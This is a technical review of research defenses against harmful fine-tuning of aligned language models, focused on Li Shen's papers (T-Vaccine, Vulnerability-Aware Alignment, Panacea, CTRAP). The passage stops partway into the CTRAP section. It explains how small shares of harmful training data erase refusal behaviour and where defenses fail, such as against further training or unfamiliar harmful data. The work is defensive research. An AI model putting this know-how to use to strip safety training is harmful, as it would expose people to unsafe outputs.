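# Li Shen's defenses against harmful fine-tuning of aligned language models

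## Li Shen, the harmful fine-tuning problem and the Vaccine method

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-aligned language model on data that contains harmful examples, whether deliberately or by accident. Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer safely, but it is fairly easy to undo. A few harmful examples among many ordinary ones can make the model answer requests it used to refuse. The problem most directly affects fine-tuning as a service, in which a provider trains its own model on data that a customer uploads and then hosts the result. Li Shen, an optimization researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, has co-written several defenses against harmful fine-tuning, chiefly T-Vaccine in 2024 and Panacea, CTRAP and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment in 2025.

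Shen received a doctorate from South China University of Technology in 2017, worked at Tencent in Shenzhen and at JD Explore Academy in Beijing, and then joined the School of Cyber Science and Technology on Sun Yat-sen University's Shenzhen campus. These details come from the entry *Li Shen 0008* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography that lists at least eleven people named Li Shen. By early 2025 the entry listed 97 conference papers, most of them on optimizers, federated learning, model merging and reinforcement learning, and a small share on harmful fine-tuning.

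Shen's role varies across the four defenses. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), which introduced T-Vaccine, has Guozhi Liu as first author, Weiwei Lin as corresponding author and Shen as last author. Yibo Wang is the first author of *Panacea* (2025), and Shen is the third of nine authors and the corresponding author. Shen is last and co-corresponding author of *CTRAP* (2025) and third author of Vulnerability-Aware Alignment. Tiansheng Huang of the Georgia Institute of Technology co-wrote the first three papers but not the fourth. These defenses build on work led by Huang, of which Shen is not an author. That work starts with Vaccine, by Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu, all at Georgia Tech.

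### Fine-tuning as a service

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) describes a setting that later papers mostly keep. The provider first aligns a pre-trained model on its own dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A customer then uploads n training examples for some task, of which a share p, the harmful ratio, is harmful. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, 100 of the examples are harmful. The provider runs standard supervised fine-tuning on the whole upload, hosts the resulting model, and is liable for its output. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface is the usual example.

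Two assumptions make this hard. The first is that the provider aligns the model before seeing any customer's data, so it cannot tailor the alignment to the upload. The second, in Liu and colleagues' version of the threat model, is that nobody can easily tell harmful examples from benign ones during training. The second assumption is less firm than the first. Huang and colleagues themselves argue that uploads with a high harmful ratio should be rarer because ordinary screening would catch them more easily, so their main experiments stop at p = 0.2.

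When a model's weights are released openly, whoever downloads them runs the training, decides how long it lasts and doesn't have to account to anyone for the data. A provider that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights, so it can screen the uploaded data, choose the training settings, alter the training itself, or repair the model before anyone sends it a prompt. For instance, the provider can impose a low learning rate. In the Vaccine experiments, the customer's stage uses a rate a hundred times lower than the alignment stage, because Huang and colleagues found that a low rate weakened the harmful effect without reducing accuracy. A post-fine-tuning defense, which repairs the model after the customer's fine-tuning, also needs a provider who still holds the model. An alignment-stage defense, which the provider applies once before any customer arrives, would still be present in openly released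 weights, but whoever downloaded them could keep training until the defense failed.

Huang and colleagues list 24 defenses, grouped by when they act: five at the alignment stage, fourteen during the customer's fine-tuning and five afterwards. They argue for defending at the alignment stage because it costs less. A provider pays for alignment once and every later customer starts from the same model, whereas the other kinds of defense add computation to each request. Lower cost doesn't make a defense strong, however, and Liu and colleagues, who also work at the alignment stage, concede that such defenses have turned out to be fragile.

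### What the experiments measure

Most papers in this literature report the same two numbers. One is the harmful score, the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model classifies as harmful, so lower is safer. Huang and colleagues compute it from 500 test prompts. If the moderation model flags 241 of the answers, the score is 48.2. The prompts come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety by human annotators, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. BeaverTails also supplies the safe answers for alignment, the harmful examples in the customer's upload, and the moderation model.

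This makes the experiments easy to compare but rather narrow. A good score shows that a defense resists the same kind of harmful data it was trained on, as measured by a judge built from the same source. The sample is also small. With 500 prompts and a score near 50, one standard error is about 2.2 points, so a gap of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

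Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's own task. The usual tasks are SST2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), AGNEWS (sorting news articles into four topics) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems). *CTRAP* specifies that an answer counts as correct on SST2 and AGNEWS if the label is right, and on GSM8K if the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. A defense has to be judged on both numbers because it could prevent harmful learning by stopping the model from learning anything from the customer's data.

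### Sharpness-aware minimization

The central step in Vaccine is one that optimization researchers already knew from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training looks for weights w at which the loss L(w) is low. The loss may be low at exactly that point and climb steeply right beside it, and models that settle in such sharp spots tend to do worse on new data. SAM therefore asks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change e to them:

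min over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) ]

Here ρ (rho) is the largest allowed length of the change. Solving the inner maximum exactly is hopeless for a neural network, so SAM approximates the loss near w by a straight slope: L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + e · g, where g is the gradient of the loss. Among all changes of length at most ρ, the one that raises this expression most points straight along the gradient, which gives

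e = ρ × g / ‖g‖

Each training step then has two halves. The first computes g and shifts the weights by e, in the direction that increases the loss. The second computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and the optimizer applies it to the original weights. Each step therefore needs two forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. Substituting e into the approximation gives L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so to a first approximation SAM adds a penalty proportional to the gradient norm.

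Shen has worked on SAM for years. In *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger*, Mi, Shen and colleagues (2022) asked whether SAM needs to perturb every weight. Earlier research had suggested that only about 5% of a network's parameters are sharp, and Mi and colleagues found that SAM's gradients differed little from ordinary ones for most weights. Their variant multiplies the perturbation e by a mask of zeros and ones, so that only the selected weights are perturbed. With half the weights unperturbed, it matched or beat full SAM on standard image-classification tests. The time saving was still only potential, since it depends on hardware that can exploit the zeros. The T-Vaccine paper later examined much the same question for the layers of a language model.

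Two further papers apply SAM to federated learning, where many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. Each device can compute e only from its own data, and flattening its own loss does not necessarily flatten the shared model's loss. In *Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) address this by having the server keep an estimate of the common perturbation and pull each device's perturbation towards it. *FedSpeed* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser variant of SAM, in which each device blends the ordinary gradient with a second one taken after a step uphill. Shen is the corresponding author of all three papers. Tiansheng Huang is the third author of *FedSpeed*, so Huang and Shen were publishing together on training that steps uphill before going downhill a year before Vaccine appeared.

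### Vaccine

Huang and colleagues first examined how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations. They ran the alignment data through the model before and after the customer's fine-tuning, recorded the output of each attention layer both times, and measured the length of the difference. They call this shift harmful embedding drift. It grew with the harmful ratio, as did the harmful score and the model's loss on the alignment data.

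Training on a customer's data changes how the model processes the alignment data because both pass through the same weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + D, the layer's output for an alignment example changes from Wx to Wx + Dx, where Dx is the drift.

Vaccine rehearses this during alignment. It adds a perturbation to the output of every layer and trains the weights to keep the alignment loss low regardless. The optimization problem is SAM's, with activations in place of weights, and the same straight-slope argument solves it. For layer l the perturbation is

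e_l = ρ × g_l / ‖(g_1, …, g_K)‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output and the denominator is the length of all K layers' gradients strung together. A first pass computes these gradients. A second pass adds the perturbations as the data flows through the model, and the optimizer updates the weights from the result. Once alignment ends the perturbations disappear, and the customer fine-tunes an ordinary model.

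In a model with two layers, gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ = 1, the combined gradient length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The first layer receives a perturbation of length 3/5 = 0.6 and the second one of length 4/5 = 0.8. Their combined length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, the maximum allowed. This limit applies to the layers together, and the layer to which the loss is more sensitive receives a larger perturbation.

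Because the provider has not seen the customer's data, Vaccine uses a worst-case perturbation for the alignment loss instead of predicting the drift that data will cause. A model that tolerates the worst shift of length ρ should also tolerate any real drift within that length, as far as the linear approximation holds. However, the real drift may exceed ρ.

The two formulas show that Vaccine shares mathematics with Shen's work, but the extent of Shen's influence is unclear. Huang and colleagues write that their algorithm "has a similar form" to SAM and to an older method for constructing adversarial examples, citing Foret's paper and four of Shen's, including *FedSpeed* and the sparse-perturbation paper. On the origin of the idea, they say that conditions for "immunization" proposed by Domenic Rosati and colleagues guided the work, and they thank Divyesh Jadav of IBM Research for discussing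 the initial idea. Huang certainly knew the uphill step from working with Shen, and it would be unsurprising if that helped, but nobody has said so in print.

The main experiment used Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 SST2 examples. The SFT baseline is the same model aligned by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no special defense.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
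|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT baseline | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy, SFT baseline | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy, Vaccine | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

The baseline's accuracy barely changes as its harmful score rises, so a provider who checks only whether the customer's task works will not notice the problem. Vaccine lowers the harmful score at every ratio, by up to 9.8 points, and usually reduces accuracy by a point or two.

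Much of Vaccine's lead comes from a better starting point rather than resistance to harmful training, because it is already 6.2 points ahead with no harmful data. The resistance shows at p = 0.05, where the baseline has risen 4 points from its clean-data score and Vaccine only 0.4. By p = 0.2, Vaccine has risen more than the baseline (14.2 points against 11.4), and its lead is down to 3.4 points, which is close to the noise. Vaccine's absolute score is also high, at 43.8 before any customer has fine-tuned the model, which means the moderation model flags more than two in five answers from a supposedly safe model.

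On other tasks, Vaccine cut the harmful score by 11 points for AGNEWS, 13.8 for AlpacaEval (a test of general instruction-following), and only 3.4 for GSM8K, where both models' scores stayed at 65 or above.

There is better evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed perturbation with random noise, accuracy fell sharply before safety improved much. One noise level gave a harmful score of 53.6 and accuracy of 69.6, while Vaccine at ρ = 2 gave 49.0 and 93.6. Raising ρ improves safety further but lowers accuracy; at ρ = 10, the harmful score was 44.2 and accuracy was 89.0.

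The same experiment casts some doubt on drift as the explanation. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about how strongly they claim it, calling drift a "probable cause" in the abstract, a conjecture in the analysis and "the cause" in their list of contributions. They propose that drift raises the loss on the alignment data, which in turn leads to harmful answers. The timing is consistent with this, since in the baseline drift starts to climb at around step 1,000 of fine-tuning and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. But raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the alignment loss at the end of fine-tuning from 0.0437 to 0.0075, while the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. Drift may well be part of the problem, but a model can evidently retain its alignment examples and still answer new harmful prompts badly, so the loss on those examples looks like a poor guide to safety on unseen ones.

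The extra computation is a smaller worry. The second pass roughly doubles the time per alignment step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B on an A100 data-center graphics processor, and adds about 0.1 GB to the 38 GB of memory that ordinary alignment takes. Perturbing the model only at every hundredth step brought the time to within 2% of ordinary training and raised the harmful score by just 0.6 points.

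### Other work from Huang's group

Booster (2024), by Huang, Hu, Fatih Ilhan, Selim Tekin and Ling Liu, is another defense applied during alignment. It simulates a small training step on harmful data and penalizes the model according to how much that step lowers the loss on such data, so that real harmful training later progresses more slowly.

Antidote (2024), by Huang, Bhattacharya, Joshi, Kimball and Liu, is a defense applied after fine-tuning and one of the baselines in *Panacea*. It uses a set of harmful examples to find the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, then sets those weights to zero.

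*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) is a survey by the same five authors as Booster, who have kept updating it as new papers appear. In 2025 the group followed it with *Virus*, which showed that screening the uploaded data alone is not enough, and *Safety Tax*, which found that safety alignment makes large reasoning models worse at reasoning.

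## T-Vaccine and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, applied before fine-tuning

Vaccine perturbs every layer of the model and weights all alignment examples equally. Shen's two alignment-stage defenses each change one of these choices. T-Vaccine perturbs only some of the layers, and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) gives more weight to the examples a model is most likely to forget.

### T-Vaccine

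Vaccine perturbs every layer, so it has to keep every layer's activations, gradients and perturbations in GPU memory. Liu and colleagues tested whether perturbing fewer layers would be enough by applying Vaccine to the first few layers of Llama2-7B, then to progressively more of its 32 layers. Perturbing about 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.60, while perturbing all 32 gave 23.75, so perturbing the last dozen apparently made the model less safe.

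Trying every combination of layers would take too long, so Liu and colleagues looked for a quicker way to identify the layers that matter. They ran harmful prompts with harmful answers through the model and measured the gradient norm at each layer, meaning how strongly a small change in that layer's output affects the loss on those answers. The last 10 layers had smaller norms than the first 20, which fits the first result. This is still fairly weak evidence for calling some layers "safety-critical". The first experiment always added layers in order from the first, so it doesn't show whether perturbing the last layers is harmful in itself or whether perturbing 32 layers is too many.

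T-Vaccine repeats the measurement every 200 training steps. If s_l is the gradient norm at layer l, the probability of choosing that layer is

p_l = s_l / (s_1 + … + s_L)

In a three-layer model with norms of 6, 3 and 1, the sampling probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At each step, T-Vaccine samples a few layers (eight by default) according to their probabilities and freezes the rest. Layers with low probabilities are still sampled occasionally. T-Vaccine then makes Vaccine's two passes over the alignment data, but perturbs and updates only the sampled layers.

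The perturbation formula is Vaccine's, with one change in the denominator:

e_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g_S‖

Here g_S concatenates the gradients of only the sampled layers, so fewer layers share the same total ρ. If all the layers' gradients had the same norm, each of Vaccine's 32 layers would receive a perturbation of ρ/√32, or about 0.18ρ, and each of T-Vaccine's eight layers would receive ρ/√8, or about 0.35ρ. Liu and colleagues also set ρ to 3 for T-Vaccine and 2 for Vaccine, so each sampled layer's perturbation would be about three times as large as in Vaccine.

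They aligned the models on 2,000 safe examples and used 200 harmful ones to measure the layers. Both stages used LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples. TAR, by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, is a rival defense that trains the model against simulated harmful fine-tuning.

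| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 1.00 | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | 79.24 | 39.49 |
| Vaccine | 1.20 | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 59.88 | 27.95 |
| TAR | 0.40 | 11.38 | 19.16 | 35.73 | 53.69 | 24.07 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.80 | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 48.30 | 19.76 |

Unlike in the original Vaccine experiment, all four models start about equally safe, scoring about 1 or less on clean data, so the differences do reflect resistance to harmful training. But the resistance is limited, since the moderation model flags nearly half of T-Vaccine's answers at p = 0.4. T-Vaccine's average fine-tuning accuracy is 91.96, about the same as Vaccine's 91.56 and below the baseline's 94.44.

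T-Vaccine's lead over Vaccine is larger on AGNEWS (a harmful score of 9.58 against 27.54) and GSM8K (17.96 against 34.33). The lead varies more between models. T-Vaccine scores 25.55 on Gemma-2-2B and Vaccine scores 34.13, but the two are less than a point apart on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B. On Qwen2-7B, the SFT baseline already scores 2.59, so there was almost no harmfulness for either method to reduce.

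It is less clear whether the safety gain comes from choosing layers by gradient norm. Perturbing a fixed block of about 20 layers scored 14.60, and T-Vaccine scored 14.97 under the same conditions. The natural test would be to sample eight layers with equal probability, but the preprint does not include this experiment.

T-Vaccine's results also vary erratically with ρ. Raising ρ from 4 to 5 lowered the harmful score from 19.76 to 10.56, and raising it to 6 brought it back to 16.57. These swings look more like noise than evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that perturbations can be too weak or too strong. They are about as large as the gap between Vaccine and T-Vaccine at p = 0.1. Still, T-Vaccine beat Vaccine's 23.75 at all six values of ρ and leads at every harmful ratio, so its advantage is probably real, though the size is uncertain. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle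 of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly warns that badly chosen settings for Vaccine and Booster can make the defense fail or the training unstable.

The clearest gain is in memory. Frozen layers need no stored activations or gradients, so peak memory use falls from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB. That is just under the 24 GB on a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090, though Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a 48 GB card. Sampling 17 layers instead of eight takes 29.97 GB and lowers the harmful score by less than a point. Sampling five uses 2.5 GB less than sampling eight but raises the score to 20.36.

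Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine needs a set of harmful answers. Liu and colleagues tested it only on models aligned by supervised fine-tuning. They lacked the hardware for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they call the standard method of alignment, because it needs several models in memory at once. They also did not test T-Vaccine on models that handle images or other media. They later published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* (2025), with Yuren Tao as an additional author and Shen still listed last.

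### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the alignment data rather than the model's layers. They fine-tuned an aligned model and repeatedly tested it during training on the prompts from its alignment set. An example's forgetting count is the number of checks at which the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt it answered safely before fine-tuning. If this happens at three checks out of ten, the count is 3. An example is "forgotten" if its count is above zero.

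When the customer's task was SST2, a harmful ratio of 0.1 or 0.2 roughly doubled the share of forgotten examples compared with clean data. The model tended to forget the same examples each time, even when Chen and colleagues switched the task to GSM8K or AGNEWS. The forgotten examples were a minority, and their loss rose more steeply when the weights changed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary alignment training, which minimizes the average loss. The larger group of examples dominates that average, so the model learns the smaller group less securely.

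Since the provider doesn't have the customer's data yet, VAA starts with a trial attack. The provider fine-tunes an already aligned model on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. It records the forgetting count of each alignment example during this run. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group. The provider then aligns a fresh model using this split.

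#### Training on the worse group

The second stage adapts group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied it on image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their ordinary models distinguished land birds from water birds with 97.3% accuracy overall but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

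Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO can lose its advantage when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group to improve. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO reached 86.7% only after they added a much stronger penalty on large weights.

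A model with 7 billion parameters can presumably fit 2,000 alignment examples just as easily. VAA, however, doesn't rely on the plain loss. For each group it uses

f = (1 − λ) × L(w) + λ × L(w + e)

where L is the group's loss and e is a SAM perturbation of the weights, computed from that group's own gradient. If the plain loss is 1, the perturbed loss is 3 and λ (lambda) is 0.5, the group loss is 2. During training λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights move. The perturbed loss can stay high after the plain loss has fallen, which may help VAA avoid the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found, although Chen and colleagues do not make this argument.

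A sampler decides which group to train on. It holds a probability q for each group, starting at 0.5 and 0.5, and each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group according to the probabilities and take a batch of examples from it.
2. Compute the group loss f and divide it by the group's probability to get a reward, r = f / q.
3. Multiply that group's probability by exp(η × r), where η (eta) is the step size, then rescale both probabilities so that they add up to 1.
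4. Update the model to lower f.

Suppose the sampler draws the first group, whose loss is 2, and the step size is 0.1. The reward is 2 / 0.5 = 4, and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, so 0.5 becomes 0.746. The other group stays at 0.5, and rescaling gives about 0.60 and 0.40. If the sampler next draws the second group, whose loss is 1, the same calculation moves the probabilities to about 0.54 and 0.46. The first group remains ahead because its loss was higher. Dividing by q compensates for the sampler drawing low-probability groups less often. Once training ends, the provider discards the sampler and keeps the model.

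#### Results

Chen and colleagues updated every weight in both stages instead of using LoRA, on the grounds that full training may do more damage to alignment. They used a harmful ratio of 0.1 and got these harmful scores on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters:

| Customer's task | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 32.87 | 33.07 | 41.63 | 30.48 | 34.51 |
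| Vaccine | 27.69 | 30.28 | 34.66 | 32.47 | 31.28 |
| Booster | 25.90 | 31.87 | 41.04 | 40.24 | 34.76 |
| VAA | 20.00 | 21.12 | 31.08 | 27.09 | 24.82 |

VAA has the lowest score on every task, but on AlpacaEval it is only 3.4 points below the baseline. Average fine-tuning accuracy is 56.77 for VAA and 56.23 for the baseline. The two models solve only 8.6% and 6.8% of GSM8K problems, so that task is a weak test of whether VAA lets a model learn.

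Fine-tuning on purely benign SST2 data gave a harmful score of 12.35 with VAA and 23.11 with the baseline. At a harmful ratio of p = 0.2, the scores were 25.30 and 38.84. Most of VAA's advantage is therefore present without any harmful data, which is useful because fine-tuning on ordinary uploads also weakens refusals. However, VAA's score rises almost as fast as the baseline's as the harmful ratio increases.

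Chen and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, again on SST2:

| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| VAA | 20.00 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| No grouping | 26.42 |
| Fixed sampling that favors the smaller group | 28.64 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 |

Assuming the version without grouping still perturbs the weights, about half of VAA's 12.9-point improvement over the baseline comes from perturbation and half from grouping. Grouping helps only with the adaptive sampler, since fixed sampling did worse than no grouping. Swapping a tenth of the examples between groups made the result about a point worse, so the trial attack doesn't have to sort them perfectly.

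VAA needs about 1.5 times as much backpropagation as the SFT baseline, while Vaccine needs twice as much and Booster three times. VAA needs less because it gradually raises the share of steps with a perturbation from 0 to 100%, so on average half the steps take two passes and half take one. The 1.5 figure covers the alignment training but not the trial attack, which requires an aligned model, a separate fine-tuning run and repeated checks of all the alignment examples.

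A provider might be able to reuse the groups for another model. Chen and colleagues used the groups from Llama to align Qwen2.5-7B without repeating the trial. After five epochs of fine-tuning (five passes through the data), the harmful score was 22.11, compared with 33.07 for the baseline. They take this as evidence that the same examples are vulnerable in different models. The result is suggestive, but they did not test Qwen2.5 without grouping or with its own groups, and about half the benefit on Llama does not seem to depend on the groups.

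Chen and colleagues presented VAA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They acknowledge that the method does not fully prevent alignment from breaking down, and that splitting the data into only two groups is crude. They suggest a continuous measure of vulnerability that would need no trial attack.

### Choosing the alignment data

VAA changes how often the model sees each alignment example. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, October 2025) instead trains a selector to choose which examples to keep, and leaves out the rest. Shen is the fifth of its seven authors, and Huang is the third.

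The selector gives each alignment example a weight. At each step, it briefly trains a copy of the model on the weighted examples, simulates a small step of harmful training, and then measures the loss on a separate set of safe answers. It raises the weights of examples that keep this loss low. The provider then aligns the real model on only the examples with the highest weights.

With GSM8K as the customer's task, Liu and colleagues kept 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples. Llama2-7B aligned on these examples had an average harmful score of 61.58, compared with 62.08 for the full set and 65.12 for a random 5,000. The benefit is mostly faster alignment, which took 1.28 hours instead of 3.03. Selection took 3.87 hours, so it saves time only if the provider reuses the chosen data. Liu and colleagues recommend reusing it across models, but in their tests they used the same model for selection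 and training.

*Pharmacist* can also be combined with other defenses, with mixed results. With T-Vaccine, the selected data lowered the harmful score from 54.60 to 51.30, but a random selection lowered it to 52.40. With Vaccine and Booster, the full dataset was safer than the selected data. These runs also show that T-Vaccine saves memory but not time. On the full dataset it took 7.27 hours, while Vaccine took 6.02 and ordinary alignment about 3.

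Switching datasets made far more difference than selecting examples within one. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave an average harmful score of 62.08 when Liu and colleagues aligned the model on BeaverTails, but 25.92 when they used all 5,018 examples of RepNoise-Refusal, an enriched version of BeaverTails. T-Vaccine and VAA also took their alignment data from this enriched dataset, which probably explains why T-Vaccine's experiments started from such low scores.

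Outside evidence indicates that the choice of data matters. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment lasts longer when the alignment data is unlike the customer's data. They compared a model's internal representations of the two datasets, then aligned Llama-2 models on the alignment examples most similar to the customer's data, the least similar ones or a random selection.

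For the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Alpaca, aligning on the 5,000 most similar examples gave a harmful score of 44.67, compared with 41.33 for a random 5,000 and 39.67 for the 5,000 least similar. With the 13-billion-parameter model and a chat summarization task, the difference between most and least similar reached 10.33 points. There were exceptions, such as one wholly harmful dataset on which the smaller model did slightly better with the similar examples. Aligning on all 7,774 examples lowered the Alpaca score to 32.33, better than any selection of 5,000.

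*Pharmacist* includes this selection rule as a baseline. On BeaverTails, choosing the examples least similar to the customer's data gave an average harmful score of 76.72, more than 11 points worse than choosing at random. On RepNoise-Refusal, the rule made almost no difference. Answer quality may explain the conflict with the results of Hsiung and colleagues, who replaced the answers in BeaverTails with ones from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model already trained to refuse. Liu and colleagues kept the original answers. In the *Pharmacist* test, the score was 76.00 even after fine-tuning on clean data, against 59.70 for random selection, so the model had apparently learned little about refusing from the examples least like math problems.

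## Panacea and CTRAP, which repair or disable a model that learns harm

T-Vaccine and VAA try to make safety alignment harder to undo. Shen's other two methods, Panacea and CTRAP, assume that a model will learn harmful behavior if it trains on enough harmful data. Panacea shifts the model's weights after the customer's fine-tuning to suppress that behavior. CTRAP acts during alignment and prepares the model to break down if someone later trains it on harmful data.

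### Defenses that wear off

In *Panacea*, Yibo Wang and colleagues first tested how long protection lasts from two alignment-stage defenses, Vaccine and RepNoise. RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise. With more fine-tuning steps, models trained with either defense still learned the harmful behavior.

Biao Yi and colleagues ran a similar test in *CTRAP*, using RepNoise and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make harmful answers less likely. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Both defended models started out safer than the undefended one, but Yi and colleagues report that both became as harmful after about 400 steps, or roughly eight passes through the data. This slightly understates NPO's effect. In the detailed results of the 2025 preprint, the final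 harmful scores with 500 examples were 52.6 for the undefended SFT baseline, 53.4 for RepNoise and 44.2 for NPO.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for three epochs. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. A defense could still help a good deal despite that increase, but on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model, and in some runs the training restored harmful behavior only by damaging the model's general ability.

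### Panacea

Wang and colleagues then tried a very crude method, adding random noise to the weights of a model after harmful fine-tuning. The harmful score fell, but so did fine-tuning accuracy, to 0.7% at a noise intensity of 0.1. They take the lower harmful score as a sign that a perturbation can "recover the model from harmful behaviors". At that intensity, though, the model can hardly do anything, and a model that produces nonsense will also get a low harmful score. As with Vaccine, a useful perturbation evidently needs a carefully chosen direction.

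Panacea computes that direction from a set of harmful prompts and harmful answers that the provider keeps for this purpose. Let L_task be the loss on the customer's data and L_harm the loss on the harmful answers. A high L_harm is good here, because it means the model is unlikely to give those answers. Panacea looks for weights w that minimize

L_task(w) − λ × [ L_harm(w + e) − L_harm(w) ]

where e is the perturbation of length at most ρ that raises L_harm the most. The first term teaches the customer's task. The bracket is the rise in harmful loss when the provider adds e, and λ sets how much that rise counts. If L_harm is 0.5 at w and 2.5 at w + e, the bracket is 2.

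Training goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of L_task on a batch of the customer's data and the gradient g_h of L_harm on a batch of harmful data.
2. Compute the perturbation, e = ρ × g_h / ‖g_h‖.
3. Compute the harmful gradient again at w + e, and use all three gradients to update w.
4. When training ends, add the last e to the weights and host the result.

Panacea computes e with the formula from SAM. SAM uses the perturbation to make training harder and then discards it, whereas Panacea keeps the last one in the finished model. The customer therefore receives w + e, although the objective measures the customer's task only at w. Accuracy on that task depends on e disturbing harmful answers much more than it disturbs the task.

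#### Results

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report an average harmful score of 19.1 with Panacea, 22.3 with Antidote, which sets harmful weights to zero, and 40.3 with the SFT baseline, which has no defense. Antidote therefore achieves most of Panacea's improvement over the baseline. They also report that Panacea does not reduce fine-tuning accuracy.

They also measured the harmful score with and without the final addition of e. It was 44.3 without e and 20.1 with it. The weights from the training loop are thus about as harmful as those of an undefended model, and nearly all of the reduction comes from adding e.

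Panacea is suited almost only to fine-tuning services. Anyone other than the provider who ran the training could skip the last step, and the other steps would offer almost no protection. Releasing the finished weights would also be risky, because the model has already learned the harmful behavior and only a small shift suppresses it, which further training could plausibly undo. Panacea also has to run again for every customer, since e depends on the weights at the end of that customer's training.

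The strength of the effect depends on λ. Setting it to 0.01 cut the harmful score to 5.3, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.7 to 8.7. A provider would struggle to sell a service that nearly halves the customer's accuracy, so the usable range of λ is limited. The method also protects poorly against large amounts of harmful data, with harmful scores of 49.4 to 65.5 at harmful ratios between 0.3 and 0.5.

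The source of the harmful data matters too. Wang and colleagues tested this with AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful prompts, at a harmful ratio of 0.1:

| Harmful score on AdvBench | Usual harmful data | Harmful data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 17.69 | 84.81 |
| Panacea | 1.54 | 41.73 |

The second source was far more damaging even without a defense, which explains part of the rise from 1.54 to 41.73. But Panacea also removed a smaller share of the baseline's score, about half compared with about 91% for the first source. This is probably because e points away from the kind of harm in the provider's own dataset, which other kinds overlap only partly. The second column is probably more realistic, since a real provider doesn't know what an attacker will upload.

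Wang and colleagues also found that some layers of a model matter more for safety than others, which fits the premise of T-Vaccine. They acknowledge that they tested Panacea only with LoRA and on fairly small open models, and that ρ may need tuning for other models.

### CTRAP

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", is based on a criticism of selective unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Yi and colleagues argue that selective unlearning methods such as RepNoise and NPO fail because they preserve the model's general ability to understand language and learn quickly. With that ability, a model can learn the pattern in a set of harmful examples even if it has lost the specific knowledge it once had. On this view, a defense has to remove the general ability itself, but only when someone trains the model to be harmful.

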